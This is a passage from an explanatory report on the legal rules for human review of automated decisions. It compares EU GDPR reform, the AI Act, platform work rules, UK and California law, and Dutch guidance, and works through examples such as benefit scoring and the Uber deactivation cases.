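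The proposal could also have narrowed Article 22 indirectly, by changing what counts as personal data. Under the Commission's text, information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. A scoring company that receives only coded records might then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it, even if the lender could match every score to a name. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the new definition in a joint opinion in February 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

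The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, moved back towards the existing law. Their first draft, in February 2026, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April the Council's presidency, then held by Cyprus, reintroduced a milder amendment in a second draft. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining that draft, describes this as a "prohibition with limited exemptions" that also keeps the "rights-based nature" of the provision, wording that could support either side of the old dispute. The second draft leaves the GDPR's three exceptions unchanged and moves the Commission's point about contracts into recital 38.

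The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the draft of 21 May, follows the same approach. Set beside the current law and the Commission's proposal, it looks like this:

| | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening rule | A right not to be subject to a solely automated decision | Solely automated decisions allowed only in listed cases | The right restored, with the exceptions in the same paragraph |
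| Contract exception | The decision must be necessary for the contract | Necessary, even if a human could make the decision | Necessary, with the point about humans in recital 38 |
| Human intervention on request | For contract and consent | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Under recital 38 of the May draft, the fact that a human could also take the decision "does not prevent the controller" from automating it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the controller should choose the least intrusive one.

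This is now in a recital, which guides the interpretation of a law but cannot override its articles, so a company would have weaker support than under the Commission's version. It would still have some support, since the Court of Justice relied on recital 71 in SCHUFA. However, the current article requires the decision to be necessary for the contract, whereas the May draft requires "such processing" to be necessary. Read literally, that makes the necessity of the automation the test again, which the recital is meant to avoid. This may not have been intended, but a court would have to reconcile the article and the recital.

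Some businesses thought the Council had given up too much. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO*, a submission from April 2026 in the German parliament's lobbying register, complains that the second draft hardly differs from the current Article 22 and so defeats the purpose of the reform. It also raises the fair question of whether an organisation comparing equally effective alternatives must consider a human decision as well. If so, data protection authorities could keep interpreting "necessary" as strictly as they do now. The May recital limits the comparison to automated methods, which seems to answer the question in the companies' favour.

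Two other changes in the May draft would affect people who want to challenge a decision. Organisations could refuse a request as excessive if they prove that the person making it has an abusive intention, though repeated requests would not automatically count as excessive. The Commission had aimed this rule at requests for access to data, but the Council's version appears to cover GDPR requests more generally, including requests for human intervention. The Council also limited a new exemption from the duty to tell people how their data is used. Organisations that make automated decisions under Article 22 could not use it, and Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that it would not apply to employment or to dealings with public authorities either. So the housing agency would still have to tell claimants about its software.

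The governments expected to agree on a position at the end of June. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the Czech trade association AAVIT, reports that the item came off the agenda after Germany and seven other member states asked for more time. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreement on 21 October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), by Tomas Rudl, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The governments kept the existing definition of personal data, which settles the argument about coded records for now, but White's summary of the October position does not mention Article 22. The May draft is a good indication of what the governments want on Article 22, but they may have adopted something different, so anyone who needs the exact wording should check the agreed text, Council document 14756/26.

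The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, according to the Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The members in charge presented a first draft report on 13 July 2026, according to Tar's *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* (2026). In June, MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* described a draft that would strengthen privacy protection and remove some of the measures meant to ease compliance. The Parliament may therefore end up closer to the Council than to the Commission, but a draft report can change substantially before the vote.

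Negotiations between the three institutions had not begun by 23 November 2026, according to *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026). Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, hoped to have the Parliament's position in the first quarter of 2027. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the Parliament, expected the Parliament's own negotiations to run past February. Until the new rules take effect, organisations have to comply with the present Article 22. A lender that plans to use the contract exception should write down now why it needs software to make the decision, rather than rely on a recital that may never become law.

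### Recruitment in 2027

The EDPB has announced that its coordinated enforcement action for 2027 will cover recruitment. In these actions, national data protection authorities examine the same subject in the same year, through questionnaires or investigations, and then compare their findings.

Recruitment is a sensible choice because employers can easily believe that a human makes all their decisions. Suppose a company receives 4,000 applications for a few trainee posts. Its software rejects 3,700, and two recruiters carefully read the remaining 300. The recruiters choose whom to hire, but nobody has read the 3,700 rejected applications, and recital 71 gives online recruitment without human intervention as one of its two examples. The company would have to show that it needed the software to sift the applications. At three minutes each, reading all 4,000 would take 200 hours, or two and a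 half weeks for the two recruiters. This is far fewer than the tens of thousands of applications in the EDPB's example, so an authority might reasonably ask why the recruiters could not have read them all.

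## What the AI Act, UK law and US state laws require

Article 22 of the GDPR stops applying once a person is meaningfully involved in a decision. Some newer laws still apply at that point, because they also cover software that only advises the person who decides. Others keep a test close to the GDPR's but attach different duties to it. Four questions bring out the differences:

| Law and start date | What triggers the duty? | When does the human act? | What must the human be able to do? | What can the affected person demand? |
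|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as jobs, credit and benefits | Use of a high-risk AI system, whether it decides or advises | While the system is in use, but not necessarily before each decision | Understand the system, interpret and override its output, and stop it | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| EU Platform Work Directive: national laws due by 2 December 2026 | Automated systems that make or support decisions about platform workers | Before the platform suspends or closes an account, and again on request | Override automated decisions without being punished for it | Reasons, a contact person and a review |
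| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D: 5 February 2026 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | After the decision, on request | Intervene in the decision | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
| California's SB 947: 1 July 2027 | Discipline or dismissal that relies primarily on an automated system | Before the decision | Corroborate the output or reject it | A notice, a contact person and a description of their own data |
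| California's privacy rules: 1 January 2027 for businesses already using the technology | A significant decision that technology makes without human involvement | After the decision, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Interpret the output and overturn the decision | Advance notice, an opt-out or appeal, and information about how the technology was used |

### What "effectively overseen" means in the AI Act

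The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the areas where systems usually count as high-risk, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. Software that assesses claims for housing benefit or scores people for loans is on the list. But the Act covers only AI, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. If the housing agency's software simply refused everyone whose income exceeded the limit, the GDPR would apply to it but the AI Act would not.

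Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or have it developed, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the text published by the European Commission, these people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

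An employee who sees only the warehouse worker's score of 74 and a "confirm" button has almost none of these abilities. They cannot interpret the score without knowing what went into it, and they have no way to reject it. Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 requires a human who can override the system, not just one who is present. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, adds that a regulator can easily see whether an organisation assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person could step in.

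Under Article 14, the overseer needs these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and being aware of automation bias does not prevent it. The article generally does not require anyone to look at a decision before it takes effect, so an overseer who is on the loop can be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. That is a large gap, because a false match in those settings can seriously harm someone.

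### What the organisation using the system must do

The housing agency is a "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers can organise their own staff as they choose, and the article sets no minimum time for each case. The agency could therefore argue that four reviewers with 3.6 minutes per claim are enough. A claimant's lawyer could reply that "necessary support" includes enough time to open the file. That seems the better reading, because reviewers can make little use of their authority to reject a score if they have no time to question it.

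Article 26 also covers some problems that a reviewer cannot solve alone. The agency must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. These may record that the software produced a score of 74 at 10:42 but not whether anybody opened a payslip, so the agency would need its own records of the review.

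Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of the systems listed in Annex III must also tell people when these systems make, or help make, decisions about them.

Lawmakers have weakened a separate duty to train staff. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that organisations no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their employees, only to support its development. Deployers of high-risk systems will still need competent overseers once Article 26 applies, because the change does not affect that article.

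### December 2027, and later for older systems

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The stated reason was delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The amendment is separate from the pending proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR.

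Many organisations will not have to comply in December 2027. If a system is already on the market or in use by then, the Act will apply to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that installs a scoring system in 2026 and does not change its design might never have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 for that system. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so the housing agency could wait nearly four years.

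Whether a system gets the grace period depends on when the first unit of its type and model reached the market. According to the amendment's preamble, later copies get the same grace period as long as the design stays the same. An agency could therefore buy a system in 2029 that the high-risk rules do not yet cover, because the supplier sold the first copy in 2027. Buyers who want the protections sooner can write them into the contract.

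### A right to an explanation, but from when?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as quoted in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

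The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act can apply even if a human made the decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so for solely automated decisions the GDPR's right to an explanation largely takes its place. If a loan officer considers the warehouse worker's file and refuses her mainly because of her score, the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions probably don't entitle her to an explanation from the lender, but Article 86 could. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because the GDPR right overshadows it and it covers only high-risk systems, but this underrates its use in cases like hers.

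*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. That should be the test of whether it is "meaningful". A letter telling the worker that software scored her claim and an official confirmed the result would describe the system's role, but it would not help her discover that the payroll record was wrong. The article also gives her no right to a new decision, so she would have to find that right in another law.

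The starting date of Article 86 is uncertain. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives it as 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not change that date. But the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and without those it is unclear which systems the article refers to. The amended text also exempts operators of systems in use before December 2027 from the whole Act, apart from the prohibited practices, unless the system's design later changes. Read literally, that would leave Article 86 with almost no effect until December 2027. A claimant could answer that lawmakers did not postpone the article and that Annex III already lists the systems. A deployer can avoid the argument by giving explanations now.

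### Platform workers in the EU

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive covers people who work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any decision that does equivalent harm. For other decisions that software makes or supports, the platform must oversee the effects and, at least every two years, evaluate them with workers' representatives involved.

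The platform needs enough staff to do this, and they must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. They are also protected from dismissal and other punishment for doing that job, which Article 26 of the AI Act does not offer. This protection could matter a great deal, because a reviewer whose manager counts every override as a mistake can't use that authority in practice.

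Under Article 11, workers have a right to an explanation of decisions that an automated system made or supported, and to a contact person they can discuss the facts with. If the platform suspends an account, it must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. For example, a courier suspended because the app recorded a delivery at the wrong address could send the contact person a photograph of the delivery and ask for a review.

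Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. That deadline passed recently, so a worker should first check whether their country has done so. A directive binds governments, and a worker generally can't rely on it directly against a private company, so a courier whose government is late may have to wait for the national law.

### The United Kingdom: fewer limits, similar safeguards

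The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles still concern significant decisions based solely on automated processing, but Article 22A defines "solely" to mean without meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether there was meaningful involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour.

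The biggest change is to what an organisation must show before it automates a decision. A UK lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions in the EU version. It can usually rely on any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests if the applicant's interests do not outweigh them. It does not have to prove that a loan officer couldn't have made the decision. However, it cannot rely on the new ground of "recognised legitimate interests", which covers purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies.

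Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. An organisation can fully automate a significant decision based even partly on such data in only two cases. The person must have given explicit consent, or there must be a substantial public interest and the decision must be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A British version of the housing agency that takes disability into account would therefore gain much less freedom to automate than the lender.

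Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision, let them respond to it, provide human intervention if they ask, and let them contest the result. These safeguards are close to the rights in the EU version, so the UK has mainly removed obstacles to automating decisions while keeping the remedies.

In the recruitment example from the GDPR, a company automatically rejects 3,700 of its 4,000 applicants. If the company were in the UK and used no sensitive data, it could probably do this without showing that the software was necessary, but it would have to inform all 3,700. If 5% of them asked for human review and each review took 20 minutes, recruiters would spend about 62 hours on 185 people, instead of 200 hours reading every application. No one would read the other 3,515 rejected applications, including those from any good candidates who assumed that objecting was pointless.

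Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to rule out token reviewers or to declare that a brief check is enough. Organisations that design their review process around the current definition should therefore watch for new regulations.

### California's law on discipline and dismissal

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars an employer from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a human must corroborate the decision first. If the human can't corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The law applies to public and private employers, but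 it doesn't cover decisions about hiring, promotion or pay.

A reviewer may corroborate the output with personnel files, witness interviews or a supervisor's evaluation. But the law also accepts "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS [automated decision system] output". SmarterArticles (2026), in *No Robo Bosses Act*, objects that this lets a reviewer check the system's output against the system's own data.

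Suppose the warehouse worker lives in California and her employer's software recommends dismissing her because her scanner was idle for 40 minutes. A reviewer who opens the scanner log will find the 40 idle minutes and can corroborate the output. Only a supervisor or a witness could tell the reviewer that she was looking after an injured colleague, and the law doesn't require anyone to ask them. A reviewer who learned about the injured colleague should reject the output as misleading.

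When the employer told her of the decision, it would have to give her a written notice. The notice would have to state that the employer relied primarily on software, confirm that a human corroborated the output and name someone to contact. She could ask for a description of her own data, but SB 947 doesn't give her a right to a second decision or allow her to sue. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and they can also ask a court for other remedies.

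Earlier drafts were stronger. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they would have let workers sue, given them a copy of 12 months of their data and covered "deactivation", the usual term for closing a platform worker's account. The final law also uses "employees" where the drafts used "workers", so it probably leaves out drivers who are independent contractors, the group the EU directive was meant to protect. According to SmarterArticles, a previous bill, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have required that workers be told about such systems in advance.

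Still, the law should help its enforcers by shifting the burden of proof. Once they show that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The first half of that provision refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision" and does not mention termination. The wording looks like a leftover from the drafts, but an employer accused over a dismissal might argue that the burden never shifted.

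### California's privacy rules

SB 947 leaves in place separate rules issued by the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law. The rules apply to significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare made by businesses above a certain size, but not by government agencies. A business that already uses automated technology for such decisions must comply by 1 January 2027.

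The rules apply when technology replaces a human decision or "substantially replaces" one, which they define as using the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This test is more specific than the GDPR or the UK's new articles, and a business can use it as a checklist. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that was a key factor in a human's decision. The agency dropped that wording in 2025, so a business that meets all three conditions does not have these duties, even if its employees rely heavily on the software.

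If the rules apply, the business must notify people before it uses the technology and generally let them opt out. It can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. It can also refuse for some hiring and work-allocation decisions, provided the technology works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. People can also ask how the technology reached a decision about them.

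### Colorado's unfinished rules

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. It would have covered any system that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision and let people appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed it before it took effect, and the state is now writing rules under a newer statute, the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act.

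An interim draft of those rules dates from 6 October 2026. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed on the draft later that month. Thornhill argues that telling a rejected job applicant that the employer considered "employment information" gives them nothing to investigate. If the applicant learns that the software recorded four months of relevant experience when the employer wanted twelve, they can check the record or dispute what counts as relevant.

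The comment also proposes protection from avoidable harm while a review is pending, reviewers who can change the decision, and records, made during the review, of what they considered. Colorado has not adopted these proposals. Businesses there should wait for the final rules before settling their procedures, but they could start recording specific reasons now, because those records would be useful under any plausible version of the rules.

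### How one word changes which decisions the law covers

An invented warehouse company dismisses 200 people in a year after its software gives them low productivity scores. It handles the dismissals in four ways, and the wording of a law determines which of them count:

| How the company decides | Dismissals | "Solely" automated? | "Primarily" automated? | "Materially" influenced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
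| The software sends the letter | 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A manager sees only the score and approves | 100 | Yes, if the law requires meaningful involvement | Yes | Yes |
| A manager reads the file but gives the score the most weight | 40 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A manager relies mainly on witnesses, and the score tips a close case | 20 | No | No | Probably |

A law that uses "solely" in its everyday sense would cover only 40 of the 200 dismissals. The EU and UK tests cover 140, because a manager who approves a bare score is not meaningfully involved. A "primarily" test covers 180, and a "materially" test could cover all 200.

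Amazon's practice in Baltimore shows why the second row matters. According to SmarterArticles, a lawyer for the company wrote in a 2018 letter that its system generated warnings and terminations for low productivity without input from supervisors. The company dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers at the site for inefficiency in about a year. It denied that an automatic system fired people and said that supervisors could override the process. Under a literal "solely" test, the override alone might have been a defence. Under the EU and UK tests, it would matter whether supervisors examined the cases.

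The word "primarily" gives companies less reason to add a token reviewer, since a signature doesn't stop the score from being the main reason for a decision. But SB 947 does not define the word. If a company's formula gives the productivity score 40% of the weight and three other factors 20% each, the score is the largest factor but accounts for less than half of the result. An enforcer could consider the score primary even if the company considers it secondary. The company should keep a record of the weights and of what the manager added, because it may have to prove that the score was secondary.

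"Materially" describes different things in SB 947 and the AI Act. SB 947 defines an automated system as one that assists or replaces human judgment and "materially impacts natural persons". The word here refers to how much the decision matters to the employee, and the duty to corroborate still depends on "primarily". In the AI Act, it refers to the software's effect on the decision. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, including because they do not materially influence the outcome. One example is a program that only sorts documents into folders. According to Bauer, adding a person to the process does not make a system exempt under the Commission's draft guidelines on that article if that person can't in fact overturn the system's output.

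The warehouse company could not use the exemption even for the 20 close cases, because the AI Act always treats an Annex III system as high-risk if it profiles people, and scoring individual employees on their productivity is profiling. If the company operated in the EU with a system first sold after December 2027, then no matter how carefully its managers read the files, it would need an effective overseer for the software behind all 200 dismissals.

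## Giving the first reviewer real power over the decision

Laws that call for a human reviewer usually require that person to be able to change the outcome, but leave the organisation to work out what that takes. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has published some of the most practical advice. Its draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, dates from March 2025, and the AP's *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announced the final version that July. The final version keeps the draft's four headings (people, technology and design, process, and governance). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, it still calls for reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. An organisation that used the draft should check individual points against the July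 text.

The guidance is not legally binding. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) records that several respondents to the consultation asked about its legal status. Much of the guidance concerns five conditions for the reviewer: authority, evidence, time, competence, and freedom from punishment for disagreeing.

### Authority to depart from the output

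A reviewer needs permission to reject the software's result and a practical way to do so. *Meaningful Human Intervention* describes a manager who receives an automated alert that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees immediately that the alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has ever explained how to change anything in the system. Software can also narrow a reviewer's authority by offering only "yes" or "no" where an official could once have arranged something in between.

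The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends writing the power to override into the reviewer's task description. It also recommends letting reviewers halt the whole system if they suspect a fault that affects many cases.

The housing agency must decide whether a reviewer can override the software alone. If a cautious manager requires a form and a supervisor's signature for every reversal, while confirming a refusal takes one click, reviewers with a long queue will confirm. The EDPS suggests that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects. If the agency does this, it should require two people to confirm a refusal as well as to reverse one. If reviewers note that a refusal looks wrong and the letter goes out anyway, they don't have enough authority.

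### Access to the evidence

The data a reviewer should consider may include facts the software never had. In one of the Dutch draft's examples, software flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment. In another, software draws the wrong conclusion from an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. According to the draft, a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot take such facts into account.

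More data does not always help. A model may use thousands of data points, more than anyone can take in, and requests for more documents can burden the claimant. The agency therefore has to choose what appears on the reviewer's screen and in what order. People tend to stick with their first impression, so a reviewer who sees a red "74" at the top of the page may decide the case before reaching the payslips. *Meaningful Human Intervention* suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the software's result. The agency could go further and always show the income records first. This would take some time, but reviewers would have their own view to compare with the score.

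The reviewers' written reasons show whether this is working. If those reasons only ever mention the score and the facts the software listed, the reviewers either can't get other evidence or aren't using it.

### Enough time

Meetings, training and breaks take up some of each reviewer's 150 hours a month. Suppose six hours a day remain for case files, on 20 days a month. The four reviewers then have 4 × 6 × 20 × 60 = 28,800 minutes between them, or 2.88 minutes for each of the 10,000 decisions. A proper check of a claim like the warehouse worker's might take 14 minutes:

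| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Open the case and read the score | 0.5 |
| Compare the declared income with the payroll record | 1 |
| Read the payslips | 3.5 |
| Phone the claimant or the employer | 7 |
| Record the decision and the reasons | 2 |

In 2.88 minutes, a reviewer can complete the first two tasks with 83 seconds left. That is enough time to see that the worker declared less income than the payroll record shows, but not to find the back pay that explains the difference. The reviewer would have to guess which record is right while the screen shows a score of 74.

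*Meaningful Human Intervention* says there is "no ideal time unit", because the time a reviewer needs depends on the decision. A reviewer could easily check whether someone had signed a form in 2.88 minutes, for example. The paper advises organisations to go through the process with reviewers several times to find out how long a decision takes. The EDPS recommends setting a maximum workload for each shift and giving reviewers no other tasks during a review. At 14 minutes a case, the housing agency's quota would be about 25 cases a day for each reviewer, and the agency would need 20 reviewers to check every case.

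The agency must therefore add staff or do fewer reviews. If it does neither, its logs will probably show that reviews are rushed. Reading the payslips alone takes three and a half minutes, so if most approvals take less than a minute, reviewers are usually approving cases without reading the payslips.

### Every case or a selected share

With only four reviewers, the agency could spread them across all its decisions or concentrate them on some. Suppose that a full check finds 80% of errors and a hurried one finds 20%, and leave aside any correct decisions that reviewers mistakenly reverse. The agency considers three plans:

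| Plan | Wrong refusals corrected (of 500) | Wrong payments corrected (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 10,000 decisions for 2.88 minutes each | 100 | 60 |
| Fully check all 2,000 refusals and no payments | 400 | 0 |
| Compare the income records in all refusals, then fully check the 900 that conflict and 1,000 random payments | 360 | 30 |

The mixed plan takes 28,250 minutes and assumes that 450 of the 500 wrong refusals involve conflicting income records. Checking everything corrects the fewest errors. Its hurried reviewers would have to find half of all errors, instead of a fifth, to correct as many as reviewers who check only refusals.

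Checking only refusals corrects the most errors, but the agency would not learn how many of its payments are wrong. The mixed plan provides that information and corrects only ten fewer errors. But under this plan nobody looks at the other 1,100 refusals for more than 90 seconds, so they are probably still solely automated under the GDPR, and the agency would need a law that permits them. Without such a law, it should fully check every refusal.

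Software can also choose which cases people review. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that Dutch authorities may use automated risk selection without a specific law to choose cases that a person then meaningfully assesses. They must first investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination, and reassess it periodically. Its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, a letter to the Dutch tax authority, repeats these conditions. The housing agency's software does more than select cases, because it refuses claims. The advice would fit if the only effect of a score above 70 were to send the claim to a reviewer.

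Reviewers who see only flagged people may start to assume that everyone they see has done something wrong. *Meaningful Human Intervention* therefore suggests mixing in randomly chosen people whom the software did not flag. This takes some extra time, but it gives reviewers a reason to read each file before deciding.

### Competence

A reviewer should know enough benefits law to decide a claim without the software, and enough about the software to recognise when it may be wrong. *Meaningful Human Intervention* suggests asking reviewers which inputs matter most, how changing one of them affects the result, which groups the software flags more often and how often it makes mistakes. It also cites an Austrian court ruling that organisations must train and instruct reviewers so that they do not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

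One person may not master both subjects, particularly in specialised fields such as medicine. The draft's solution is a "team in the loop", in which the people who decide cases work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. The housing agency could teach its four reviewers some statistics or give them a colleague who understands the model. Providing a colleague is probably cheaper, but it helps only if reviewers can ask about a score while the case is still open.

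A reviewer is not yet competent to review a refusal if the only reason she can give for confirming it is that the score was above 70, or if she could not decide the claim without the software.

### No penalty for disagreeing

When Poland's public employment services introduced software to profile unemployed people, staff could correct its results but rarely did. *Meaningful Human Intervention* reports that their handbook said the system recorded every change. A trainer who had helped design the tool warned them not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it" and they would have to explain themselves. Correcting a profile therefore looked riskier than leaving it alone, even though staff had the formal authority to do it.

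The EDPS wants organisations to record and analyse all overrides. This can reveal faults in the software, but if managers examine only overrides, reviewers may learn the same lesson as the Polish staff. The checklist also recommends auditing a sample of logs with different outcomes, and that sample should include cases where the reviewer agreed with the software.

Pressure on reviewers can also come from the organisation's own interests. The Dutch draft describes a hypothetical intermediary that assesses insurance claims and tells its reviewers not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. This instruction would discourage reviewers from overruling the software when doing so would cost the insurer money, but not when it would save the insurer money.

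The draft says that organisations should not punish reviewers for mistakes, but also that reviewers may face consequences for incorrect decisions. These statements are hard to reconcile, but the housing agency could do so by judging how reviewers worked instead of whether they agreed with the software. A supervisor would check a sample of approvals and overrides to see whether the reviewer had looked at the evidence and given a reason that fits it. A reviewer who read the payslips but misjudged a difficult case would get feedback, while one who repeatedly approved the software's refusals without opening the file would be held accountable.

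If overrides fall sharply when the agency starts to monitor its reviewers, and the software hasn't improved, a likely explanation is that reviewers are afraid to override it. Another is that they raise doubts informally but never record them in the file.

### Uber and Ola at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases that London drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted to know how the companies' software matched them with passengers, calculated fares and scored them for likely fraud (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). Four Uber drivers had also lost their accounts over alleged fraud. The court interpreted the GDPR's right to information about the logic of automated decisions as applying only to fully automated ones, so it had to decide whether a person had been meaningfully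 involved in these decisions.

Uber argued that people had made the final decision to close the accounts. Its software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then considered the case, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati. Internal protocols required them to analyse other facts as well as the software's information. The lower court accepted that people made the decisions, but the Court of Appeal overturned its ruling on this point, as the barristers' chambers Fountain Court notes.

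For three of the four drivers, the Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that they had contacted these drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases of the Kraków team speaking to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently. The fourth driver had a personal interview before losing the account, so the court found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened.

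On paper, the Kraków team met several of the AP's conditions. It could decide the case, two people took part, and they had instructions to look beyond the software. Uber lost because it couldn't show that they had done so. The judgment does not seem to require an interview. A reviewer who compared a driver's route with the fare might review the case thoroughly without phoning anyone, but would need to leave a record of the work. An interview also proves little by itself, because the employee who listens to the driver may have no power to restore the account.

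The court's reasoning matters to any organisation that relies on a review team. Uber responded that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers in "very specific circumstances", TaxiPoint reported, but that is true only of the facts. The review may also have to start earlier than the organisation expects. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, lists assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and closing accounts among the processes that the court considered automated decisions.

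Under the ruling, people whose cases get a real review can lose the right to information. The interviewed driver failed to show that Uber had wrongly refused the request for information, while the other three succeeded. Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the right in this way, because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person makes. Article 86 of the AI Act may eventually fill part of this gap.

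### The €824,990,000 fine

The AP fined Uber in August 2026 for a simpler failure. Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts with a "complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority. The software temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked those with low customer ratings. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber.

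The case began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The AP handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that, between 2018 and 2022, Uber breached the prohibition on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR and failed to give drivers the information about those decisions that Article 13 requires. The AP says that Uber has since stopped both violations.

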